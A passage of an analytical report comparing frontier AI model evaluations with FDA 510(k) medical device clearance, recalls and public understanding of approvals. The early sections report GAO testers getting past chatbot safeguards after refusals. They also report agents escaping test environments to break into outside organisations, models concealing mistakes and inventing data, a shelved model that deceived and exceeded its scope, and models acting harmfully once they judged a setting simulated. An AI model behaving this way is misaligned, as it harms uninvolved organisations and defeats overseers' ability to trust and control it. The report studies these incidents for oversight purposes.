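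The chatbots' safeguards responded in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the testers then got past them with common techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

These results are weak evidence about dangerous capability evaluations themselves, because the usual thresholds leave out conventional attacks. A developer could correctly report that a model was below every threshold even if the model could help with a bombing. GAO also found that the information was not new. The chatbots added speed by assembling a plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

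The results matter more for models that crossed a threshold and were released with safeguards. Developers may have stronger safeguards for biology and hacking than for other subjects, so GAO's methods might not have defeated them. But the tests show that a safeguard can detect a malicious user, respond as intended, and still fail to stop them. A system card's refusal rate would not reveal this if the testers stopped after the first refusal.

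GAO's results also help with Anthropic's claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 before its launch. An attacker with one plan in mind doesn't need a universal jailbreak. A technique that works once, on one subject, is enough. (Fable 5 came out in June, after GAO's tests, so the two findings concern different products.)

Four tests are very few. If they had been independent attempts at the same task, four successes would put the success rate for similar testers at 47% or higher, with 95% confidence. But the tasks differed in subject. Each chatbot also produced only one plan, and GAO's table of results labels the chatbots only A to D, so nobody can use it to rank them. An amateur might also do worse than a team of government investigators. The safest reading is that patient people could get past the safeguards of four leading products in the spring of 2026. It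 is unknown how often real attackers did so. The companies had released newer models by the time GAO published.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents were serious, but they happened during tests, so they don't count as failures of models that had passed.

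OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, announcing that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible for the incident as an internal research prototype "not intended for release". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their hacking ability. The main model had therefore not passed any evaluation, and the models did not have the safeguards of a finished product.

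OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identified the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They were doing capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic ran with Irregular, the evaluator that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

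Mythos 5 was released to selected customers on 9 June, so its case needs more care than a prototype's. The release date alone doesn't show whether the incident involved the released product, because a company can keep testing a model after launch. The incident took place in a test, and Anthropic wrote in a follow-up assessment in September that the test lacked the safeguards that come with its products. The incident is therefore good evidence of what the model could and would do in that setting, but poor evidence of what the version sold to customers would do.

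Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* also places the incident in a test, and *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reported that Meta blamed an error by its evaluation partner. Whatever the status of Meta's model, this too was a testing accident.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Anthropic's defence that companies test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do. That is partly fair, and a test that reveals an alarming ability has in one sense worked. But the organisations the agents broke into had not agreed to take part. Containment failed, and a developer with excellent release checks can still harm outsiders if it runs them carelessly.

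To test whether its newer models were better, Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 through it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at what Anthropic called "concerning rates". Whenever either model took a harmful action, it had first stated, correctly, that its environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to real systems. A model that holds back only when it believes the target is real would do badly in this test and well in use, but it would be dangerous whenever it mistook a real system for a simulated one.

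Both companies have since reported lesser incidents. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude got around restrictions on data or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Internal use falls between testing and release, since the model does real work but only for its developer's staff.

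*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, which later passed its dangerous capability evaluations. This happened before release, so it is not a failure after a pass. But OpenAI disclosed it on 16 September, about ten weeks after Sol's public launch, and a customer who planned to use the model for financial records might have wanted to know sooner.

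### A release that the checks stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the explanation of Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for directions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

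The predecessor was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that same month even though it had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI kept the successor in the laboratory because of how it behaved. Releasing only the first can make sense because a developer can filter requests for help with a cyberattack, but a model that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work may do so on a harmless request, which a filter would not block.

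The decision also suggests that OpenAI kept part of its promise after the GPT-4o affair. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. Sixteen months later, deception was one of the reasons for blocking a launch. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, its system card again included a deception test.

Shelving a flagship model weeks before its launch costs money, and a company that treated its tests as a formality would not have done it. This makes OpenAI's other passes somewhat more credible, at least on the qualities it tests in this way. But outsiders cannot check how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would still have shelved it if a rival had been about to launch. And if the comparison with GPT-6 Astra was decisive, OpenAI's standard depends on how good its last model was. Stelling and colleagues found a similar weakness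 in several companies' policies.

### How often do models that passed go wrong?

These cases do not show how often models that pass their checks go on to cause serious trouble. They are known because something went wrong, or nearly did, and nobody has counted the models that passed and then caused no serious trouble. Ten bad cases among 20 releases would be far more alarming than ten among 2,000.

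The number of known incidents is also unreliable. Anthropic found its three intrusions, the earliest from April, only because another company's disclosure prompted it to search. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026, the earliest from October 2025. If a model has no reported incidents, there may have been none, or its developer may not have searched.

Anthropic's search is an example of a proper count. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes figures showing that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six that involved unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six affected the same organisation. Even this rate needs careful interpretation, because a model in a properly sealed environment could not have broken into anything outside it. If only a small share of the runs had internet access, the rate among those runs was much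 higher.

To produce a similar figure for released models, developers would have to report at least four things:

- Every version they release, including small updates, with the checks it passed and the safeguards it came with. The poorly announced GPT-4o update shows why small updates belong on the list.
- How much people used each version, since a model with a billion conversations has more chances to go wrong than one with a thousand.
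- Every incident above a stated level of severity, with the version involved and whether it happened in testing, in internal use or after release.
- The searches that found nothing, so that outsiders can distinguish a clean record from an unexamined one.

OpenAI has begun to supply some of the third item. Under the procedure Fried and Sabin describe, any employee can flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, which often involve other organisations, take longer. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled.

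This is an improvement on waiting 11 months, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what counts as an incident. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Axios that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. If one company reports every suspicious upload and another reports only break-ins, the first will look more dangerous because it is more honest. OpenAI has asked governments for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability in *Democratic governance of frontier AI*. Such rules could remove that disadvantage if they defined an incident the same way for every company.

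Even a complete count would not show how much good the checks do. That would require knowing how the models that failed would have behaved in public, and developers mostly hold those models back, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers could partly answer the question by comparing models that passed narrowly with models that passed easily. If the models that passed narrowly had no more incidents, the tests would probably be measuring the wrong things.

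Withdrawals would be the simplest place to start. Each has a date and a version, and it is easier to establish that a company withdrew a model than to agree on how much harm the model did. They are an imperfect measure, because a company that reacts quickly will have more withdrawals than one that ignores complaints. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't withdraw it, whereas OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update in a day because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. But a public list of withdrawals and the checks each model had passed, similar to the list that already exists for medical devices, would allow a first estimate of how often models that pass turn out to have problems.

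## Recalls of medical devices cleared under section 510(k)

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, publishes records of how devices reached the market and which were later recalled. Researchers can therefore count how many devices passed a check but later had problems. Nobody can yet do this for frontier models.

Most reviewed devices enter the market under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer has to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale, and the FDA then "clears" the new device. About 11% of the devices cleared between 2008 and 2017 had been recalled by the end of 2019. Devices that went through a stricter review were recalled more often, and understanding why requires knowing what each review checks and which devices go through it.

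### How a device gets clearance

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of Class I, powered wheelchairs of Class II and implantable pacemakers of Class III. Most Class I devices need no review before sale, and Class II devices typically need 510(k) clearance. Class III devices normally need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Recalls are also numbered by class, but in the opposite order, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind, for a risk of serious harm or death.

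The manufacturer chooses the predicate. According to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, almost any legally marketed device can serve, including one that was itself cleared by comparison with an older device. The manufacturer submits its comparison at least 90 days before it plans to start selling. The agency usually decides within 90 days, normally without inspecting the factory first.

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), guidance for manufacturers and the agency's own reviewers, includes the example of a knee implant with a new coating. The reviewers ask five questions:

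1. Is there a valid predicate? The manufacturer names a knee implant already on sale, which has a different coating.
2. Do the two implants have the same intended use? They do.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? They do not, because the coatings differ chemically.
4. Does that difference raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? It does not. With either coating, reviewers would ask whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how the implant stays fixed in place.
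5. Do suitable tests show that the new implant is as safe and effective as the old one? To help answer this, the manufacturer can borrow test methods from a hip implant that already has the new coating.

A new device falls into Class III if it has no valid predicate, has a new intended use, or raises different safety questions. The manufacturer must then seek premarket approval (PMA) or, for a lower-risk device, ask the FDA to classify it as a new type. If the only problem is insufficient data, the manufacturer can submit more.

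The manufacturer has to show how patients fare with the new knee only if reviewers decide that the fifth question requires clinical data. By law, the FDA may request only the minimum information needed to decide whether two devices are equivalent. Dubin and colleagues write that submissions often rely on laboratory tests and descriptions.

Recalled heart devices give some idea of how rare clinical data are for devices cleared under section 510(k). *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices Between 2013 and 2022* found clinical tests before launch for 6.2% of the cleared devices and 85% of those with premarket approval (PMA). All of these devices had the most serious type of recall, so the share among cleared devices in general may be different. The FDA's public summaries may also leave out some tests.

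Even premarket approval often rests on modest evidence. Dubin and colleagues cite a review of the studies behind approved heart devices, which found that only 27% of the studies were randomized and 14% used any blinding.

Most applications succeed by either route. From 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices and approved 78% of 217 original PMA applications, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*. High pass rates do not prove that a review is lax, since manufacturers know the criteria in advance and can avoid submitting devices that have no chance of passing.

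### Chains of predicates

The FDA notes that a new device is rarely identical to its predicate. Each clearance therefore allows some change, and the new device can become the predicate for the next device.

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, a study published in *JAMA* in January 2023, covers devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. On average, their newest predicate was 3.6 years old and their oldest was 7.4. At that pace, a chain of predicates running from 2018 back to 1976, when the system began, would have about six to twelve links.

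If each device in such a chain failed 10% more often than its predicate, the failure rate would be 1.8 times the original after six links and 3.1 times after twelve. A laboratory test or a small trial could easily miss each 10% increase. The chain could just as well end in a safer device, since manufacturers often make changes to fix problems and the FDA wants more evidence when the differences are larger. But the process does not require anyone to compare the last device with the first.

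A manufacturer can also cite several predicates. The FDA's guidance describes a dialysis catheter whose external part resembles one earlier catheter and whose tip resembles another. This is acceptable because all three have the same intended use. A manufacturer may not take the intended use from one device and the technology from another that has a different use.

Outsiders often cannot see the evidence at the top of a chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two predated the 1976 law. Six had no summary in the FDA's database, although the law requires one. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details, and none included clinical data. The manufacturers may have had good evidence that they did not publish, but a surgeon checking what a later mesh was equivalent to would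 have found very little.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes a similar criticism of medical devices that use AI, arguing that gaps in evidence pass from a predicate device to the later devices cleared by comparison with it.

### What clearance assesses

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, to review the 510(k) process. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that, with some exceptions, clearance is "not intended to evaluate the safety and effectiveness of medical devices". Congress had intended the process as a temporary measure while the FDA classified every device on the market, but by 2011 it had lasted 35 years.

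A finding of substantial equivalence establishes only that a new device is as safe and effective as its predicate. Every chain of predicates goes back to devices on sale before May 1976. Advisory panels had considered the risks of each type of device to classify it, but nobody had systematically assessed the individual products. The committee therefore argued that comparing a new device with an unassessed one can't establish that the new one is safe. The main exception dates from 1990, when Congress let the FDA demand evidence of safety and effectiveness, including clinical studies, if a new technology might make a device worse than its predicate.

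The committee recommended replacing 510(k) once there was enough information to design something better. FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that both the FDA and the industry disagreed. In its guidance three years later, the agency maintained that "the principles of safety and effectiveness underlie" every 510(k) decision, and that it relies partly on its earlier finding of reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe.

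The FDA and the committee agree that the standard is comparative, but disagree about whether comparing a device with one of accepted safety amounts to assessing its safety. The FDA's position is reasonable for a device that closely resembles one doctors have used successfully for decades, and the committee thought that long use gave some confidence in the older devices. The committee's objection is stronger for a device at the end of a long chain of predicates, or one whose predicate is too recent to have much of a record.

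The committee did not think unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and said it was not suggesting that any cleared device on the market was unsafe. It thought the available information was too poor to support confident conclusions either way.

### Why 97% of recalled devices were cleared ones

In 2021, Dubin and colleagues published a study of recalls through the end of 2019 for every device that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017. This gave each device between two and twelve years of follow-up.

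| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reaching the market | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Devices cleared under 510(k) were less likely to have a recall than other devices. They made up 97% of the 3,096 devices with a recall, but 99% of all devices. If the two groups had been equally likely to have recalls, cleared devices would have made up 99% of the recalled ones too.

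The same result follows from ratios. There were 91 cleared devices for every approved one, but a cleared device was about 0.39 times as likely to be recalled as an approved one. Multiplying 91 by 0.39 gives about 36 recalled cleared devices for every recalled approved one, so cleared devices made up 97% of the recalled devices in the two groups.

The researchers also calculated hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which devices not yet recalled go on to be recalled, and which account for some devices having been on sale longer than others. The hazard for approved devices was 2.7 times that for cleared devices when counting all recalls, and 7.3 times when counting only Class I recalls. The second figure is less certain because it depends on 16 approved devices, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1.

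Recall data alone cannot separate the effect of PMA review from the effect of which devices undergo it, so the comparison does not show that PMA makes devices more dangerous. The FDA requires PMA for devices such as pacemakers because a fault in one could kill the patient, whereas a fault in a wheelchair is usually less serious. Approved devices are also more often the subject of follow-up studies, which find more faults.

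An earlier study by Day and colleagues, summarised in *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*, reached the opposite result. For the 20 companies with the most recalls, they counted 1,461 recalls for 8,202 cleared devices and 121 for 7,789 approved ones, so recalls were 11.5 times as frequent among cleared devices.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as a device. When a manufacturer modifies an approved device, it files a supplement to the original PMA. Dubin and colleagues left supplements out and found an average of 31 original approvals a year across the industry. Twenty companies could hardly have had 7,789 approved devices in two decades unless the earlier study counted supplements as separate devices. Counting supplements divides the recalls by a much larger number, which makes PMA look far safer.

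But leaving supplements out creates a bias in the other direction. A significant change to a cleared device requires a new 510(k), so the modified version counts as another device. An approved device remains a single entry however often its manufacturer changes it, and Dubin and colleagues cite medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device. If one of those changes causes a fault, as happened with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart lead, the FDA records the recall against the original. The figure of 2.7 therefore probably overstates the risk of any one version of an approved device.

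*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Frequent modifications may themselves introduce faults, but manufacturers may also file more supplements because a device already has problems.

### Predicates with recalls of their own

The FDA bars a device from serving as a predicate if the agency had it removed from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. Manufacturers carry out most recalls themselves, often by correcting a device and leaving it on sale, so a device with a Class I recall can still be a predicate.

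*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (*JAMA*, 2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44.1%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall.

Of the original devices, 104 served as predicates for 265 newer ones, and nearly half of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. The researchers found that devices whose predicates had Class I recalls had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall compared with matched controls, with a confidence interval from 3.6 to 11.4.

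This is the best evidence that a device cleared as equivalent to an earlier one can inherit its faults along with its design. A reviewer who accepts that a new pump works like the old one therefore has reason to think it may fail in the same way. But recalls may also recur because some kinds of device are difficult to make safely, or because a careless manufacturer produced both the predicate and its successor. Matching can reduce these differences between devices but rarely removes them all.

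The 44.1% figure describes only devices that had Class I recalls themselves, so it does not mean that nearly half of all cleared devices have faulty predicates. Across all 35,176 devices in the other *JAMA* study, just 6.1% cited a predicate with a Class I or II recall still in progress. Devices with three or more such predicates were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices with none, compared with an average recall probability of 11.4%. That is a large difference, but fewer than 300 devices had three or more such predicates, and the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

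The same study found that recalls were slightly more common among devices that cited more predicates, and slightly less common when even the newest predicate was relatively old. The study does not establish why, but one plausible reason is that people have had more time to discover an older predicate's faults, so a manufacturer can avoid copying them.

### Medical devices that use AI

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States have been cleared through 510(k). They include software that reads scans and machines with AI built in, and most are far narrower than a frontier model. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or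 measurement.

Manufacturers began 43.4% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. Part of that gap could arise because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 had no time for a late recall. But even after allowing for this, the estimated chance of a first recall was 3.4% within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two fifths of the five-year risk fell in the first year.

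Lee and colleagues found that a lack of reported clinical validation was associated with 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Tests on existing patient data counted as validation, as did prospective trials. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly, but larger companies may also have more users who notice and report faults.

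A later study makes the link between clinical evidence and recalls less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had recalls. The recall rate was 7.8% among devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% among those with one. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated a typical device's chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without such a study and 3.7% with one. The ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely.

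Hardware made a much clearer difference. Of the devices that combined software with equipment, 12.1% had recalls, compared with 2.1% of the 664 products that were software alone. The software products are closer to a frontier model, so their low rate is a reason not to apply the headline figures to AI models. That rate may also understate their faults, because a company can fix software with an update without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues note that their count left out such updates.

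### Recalls after a stricter review

If recalls mainly reflected weak review, they should be uncommon among devices with premarket approval (PMA). *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 193 devices approved between 2014 and 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reported that 68 of them (35.2%) had serious recalls by July 2025, and 20 had Class I recalls. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval.

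The researchers looked for warning signs that reviewers could have used, and found few. Serious recalls were more common among devices that support or sustain life than among other devices (46.7% against 30.1%). They were also more common among devices for which the FDA had required a further study after approval than among those for which it had not (40.0% against 22.6%), which suggests that the FDA had some idea which devices to worry about. Most other features of the devices, their trials and their reviews were not significantly associated with serious recalls.

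Trial design was a partial exception. Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose main trial had no comparison group, 12.4% of those whose comparison group consisted of patients from another time, and 6.3% of those whose comparison group was treated at the same time. Better trials may reveal more faults, but these percentages are based on only 20 devices with Class I recalls, and manufacturers may choose weaker designs for the devices that are hardest to study.

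According to Craven, 71.7% of the recalls had causes that predated approval, most often in the design. These faults were present during review, but the main trials typically followed patients for only six to nine months and were small compared with later use. By the rule of three, a trial of 300 patients in which no device fails can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. If surgeons then implant 50,000 of the devices, up to 500 could fail without contradicting the trial.

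### What recalls can and cannot show

The recall records show that passing an official check doesn't rule out serious defects later. Thousands of cleared devices had such defects, and so did some approved devices, which had passed a much more demanding review.

Recalls of cleared devices do not show that clearance caused the defects, since the manufacturers designed and built the devices. They also do not show how many defects premarket approval (PMA) would have prevented. Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 and found that 80 involved cleared devices. They suggested that full PMA might have revealed some of the risks sooner, but acknowledged that trials might have been too small to detect the faults. To measure the effect of stricter review, researchers would need to compare similar devices that went through different routes for reasons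 unrelated to their risk.

Recalls also provide no evidence of whether anyone misread the clearance. A surgeon can understand what substantial equivalence means, decide that a device is still the best choice, and have it fail. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out what doctors and patients think clearance means.

Defenders of 510(k) point out that most cleared devices are never recalled. Dubin and colleagues estimate that about 87% of cleared devices go nine years without any recall and 99% without a Class I recall. Recalls are even rarer in some fields. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 6.2% of 3,194 cleared devices and Class I recalls for 0.3%. Examining every tongue depressor and wheelchair as closely as a pacemaker would cost a great deal and delay useful products, and these figures suggest that the benefit would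 often be small.

A second defence is that a recall shows surveillance is working, because somebody noticed a fault and the manufacturer acted. This is partly right, and a regulator with many recalls may be doing better than one with few. But it weakens the first defence, because if recalls depend on how hard people look for faults, the absence of a recall is a null result. Its value as evidence of safety depends on whether anyone would have detected a fault.

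It is doubtful that surveillance after launch reliably catches problems with cleared devices. The study of recalled heart devices found that none of the cleared ones was under required surveillance after launch. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) called for improvements in how the FDA oversees recalls, and GAO has had the FDA's oversight of medical products on its high-risk list since 2009. The Institute of Medicine thought the surveillance data were too weak to be useful in judging the safety of devices on the market.

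The recall categories are also a rough measure of harm. Dubin and colleagues mention Essure, a sterilisation device that its manufacturer withdrew without a formal recall after serious safety concerns. They also point out that a metal-on-metal hip implant from DePuy did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler, even though the implant had a Class II recall and the stapler had the more serious Class I.

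### A new model and its predecessor

The closest counterpart to 510(k) in AI is the argument that a new model resembles a predecessor that passed, so the old evidence still applies. Google DeepMind used this argument to extend its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to immediate successors released within four months.

Device manufacturers make a similar judgement when they modify their own cleared devices. They decide whether a change could significantly affect safety and therefore needs a new 510(k). The FDA recommends that they record their reasons, which an inspector can later read. OpenAI made such a judgement badly when it expected the changes in a GPT-4o update to be subtle, and the update turned out to be sycophantic. The company had tested the update but misjudged which differences mattered, so a rule that merely required some testing would not have prevented the mistake.

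AI models can also drift as devices do. The fictitious model Larch solved 21 hacking tasks against a threshold of 30. Suppose each new version solves three more than the last. If the developer checks only that each version is close to the previous one, every version will pass, and the third successor will reach the threshold without anyone noticing a jump. The developer will catch this if it runs the full test on every version.

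AI developers have an advantage over the FDA's process because a capability threshold can stay fixed from one release to the next. They lose this advantage if they state the threshold only in words and then judge each result by how much it exceeds the last one. Comparing a model with its predecessor still helps developers decide which tests to run first. To prevent drift, they could compare each new version with the last one that had a full evaluation, even if that was several releases ago.

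The comparison is harder to justify for AI in one respect. A manufacturer usually wants its new knee implant to behave much like the old one, whereas a developer releases a new frontier model because it can do more. If the predecessor passed because it was not capable enough to be dangerous, a more capable successor lacks the property that result depended on. The FDA's second question would also be hard to answer because a general-purpose model has no single intended use to compare.

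Predecessor models are also very recent. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. Among the AI-enabled medical devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the median recall came 458 days after authorisation. If faults in frontier models took nearly as long to appear, a developer would be comparing its new model with one whose faults nobody had found yet. Faults may well appear faster in a product with many millions of users. In the GPT-4o case it took days, but ordinary users could see that fault. A dangerous capability that is rarely used could take much longer to find.

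The recall rate of cleared devices does not imply that a similar share of frontier models will fail, because the two kinds of pass come from different processes and differ in legal force. Clearance is a legal order, and a manufacturer that needs one cannot sell its device without it. A developer's own finding that a model is below a threshold has no such force, and neither does a test by the UK institute.

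Dubin and colleagues could estimate risks because they had data on more than 28,000 devices. The leading AI companies have released perhaps a few dozen major models between them, so an estimate for frontier models would be much less precise, even with complete records. The base-rate problem would also be worse. Developers generally release only models that pass under their own rules, so almost every incident after release will involve a model that passed. We therefore couldn't judge the quality of the evaluations from a finding that 97% of AI incidents involved models that had passed them.

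Medical devices have a recall system with legal definitions, public records and a regulator. Despite its weaknesses, the system lets outsiders trace a faulty product to the device it was compared with and find other products that were compared with the same device. AI developers' incident reports are mostly voluntary and do not support that kind of search. If a developer found that an old evaluation had missed a dangerous capability, customers would have no systematic way to learn which later models had relied on that evaluation.

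Some ideas for improving device clearance could work for AI even without a recall system. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data after launch. A developer could likewise set an expiry date for each evaluation result and, after that date, stop relying on the result for the model or its successors unless new tests or records of real use had confirmed it.

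## Surveys and experiments on what people take official clearance to mean

Unlike recall records, surveys can show whether people misread a clearance. Most surveys cover prescription drugs, which the FDA approves on evidence about the drug itself. A patient who takes "approved" to mean "safe and effective" is roughly right about a drug, but would be wrong about most cleared devices, which the agency has only compared with a predicate, and about a frontier model that scored below a capability threshold. Drug surveys are therefore a lenient test of how people read official decisions.

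### What the public thinks drug approval means

In 2017 the FDA surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,744 American adults. More than half understood that the agency approves a prescription drug when its benefits outweigh its risks. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don’t Really Understand Drug Approvals*, reported what they got wrong:

| Error | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Did not understand that an approved drug may not help most people who take it | 74.9% |
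| Thought that the FDA approves all over-the-counter drugs | 69.3% |
| Could not correctly report that approved drugs may cause harm | 42.9% |
| Thought that the FDA approves drug advertisements aimed at consumers | 31% |
| Thought that the FDA approves dietary supplements | 24.9% |
| Thought that an approved drug will cure the condition it treats | 17.5% |

In some of these errors, people overestimate what approval proves about a drug, and in others they overestimate how many products the agency approves. Both kinds of error have counterparts in AI. For example, a hospital manager who assumes that a government hacking test also covered medical advice makes much the same mistake as someone who thinks the FDA has approved every bottle on a pharmacy shelf.

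Some of the 42.9% in the table who answered the supplements question wrongly may have been unsure rather than holding a false belief, and another 24.5% said they did not know. The difference matters because people who are confidently wrong, unlike those who know they are unsure, have no reason to ask a pharmacist.

An earlier trial by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, published in 2011, asked about 3,000 people true-or-false questions about drug approval. Thirty-nine percent believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry, 2011, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*), and a quarter believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects (Medical Xpress, 2011). These figures probably include some guesses, since people who guess on a true-or-false question will be wrong half the time.

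Cancer patients have more reason than most people to learn what approval means. In the interviews reported in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, almost all knew that the FDA approves new cancer drugs, but few knew that drugs can be approved by different routes. Many correctly said that approval means the benefits outweigh the risks, but others thought it means that a drug "helps most people" or beats the standard treatment.

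The approval route determines how much evidence supports the approval. Someone who knows only that a drug is approved can't tell whether trials had to show that patients lived longer or just that their tumours shrank. Similarly, a customer who knows only that a frontier model passed can't tell whether it was below the threshold, above it with safeguards, or merely not objected to.

### Doctors and pharmacists

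Professionals understand the general principle better, but many are unsure of the details. Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 509 American internists, cardiologists and oncologists for *Physicians' Perspectives On FDA Regulation Of Drugs And Medical Devices*. Forty-one percent reported at least a moderate understanding of how the FDA approves drugs, but only 17% said the same about medical devices.

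These percentages are the doctors' ratings of themselves, so they do not measure how many would misread an approval. A doctor who admits to a poor grasp of device rules may well be more careful than one who doesn't. More worryingly, the researchers also found that doctors commonly think the data behind approved drugs and high-risk devices are more rigorous than they often are. Nearly all the doctors thought that randomised, blinded trials that met their main goals should be very important for approval. Yet most of the studies behind approved heart devices were not randomised, according to the review that Dubin and colleagues cited.

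*What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (Deak, 2016) describes an earlier survey by Kesselheim and colleagues, who contacted 1,148 internists and specialists and received 692 replies. The answers showed major gaps in the doctors' knowledge of drug approval standards and of the FDA's "breakthrough" label for some drugs.

*Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* is more detailed, but its sample is poor because only 226 of the 2,361 pharmacists contacted gave usable answers. Among those who answered the questions on approval, 91% knew that it typically means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. Only 58% knew that approval does not show a drug to be as effective as others already approved, and 83% gave a wrong answer about whether results have to be statistically or clinically significant. Pharmacists interested in regulation were probably more likely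 to reply, so the profession as a whole might have done worse.

Professional training therefore seems to correct the crudest errors, such as the belief that an approved drug is harmless, but it is less effective at teaching people what evidence a particular approval required. A director would need that knowledge to interpret a dangerous capability evaluation, because the conclusion depends heavily on the elicitation, the tasks and the threshold.

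### The word "cleared"

American rules give "cleared" and "approved" different legal meanings. Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), a law firm's note for device companies, explains that a company may not use the words interchangeably or suggest that the FDA has approved a device because the company has registered its factory with the agency. On a page for consumers, the FDA warns about websites that advertise devices as "FDA Registered" or "FDA Certified", sometimes next to the agency's logo, and says that such words "may be used to mislead you".

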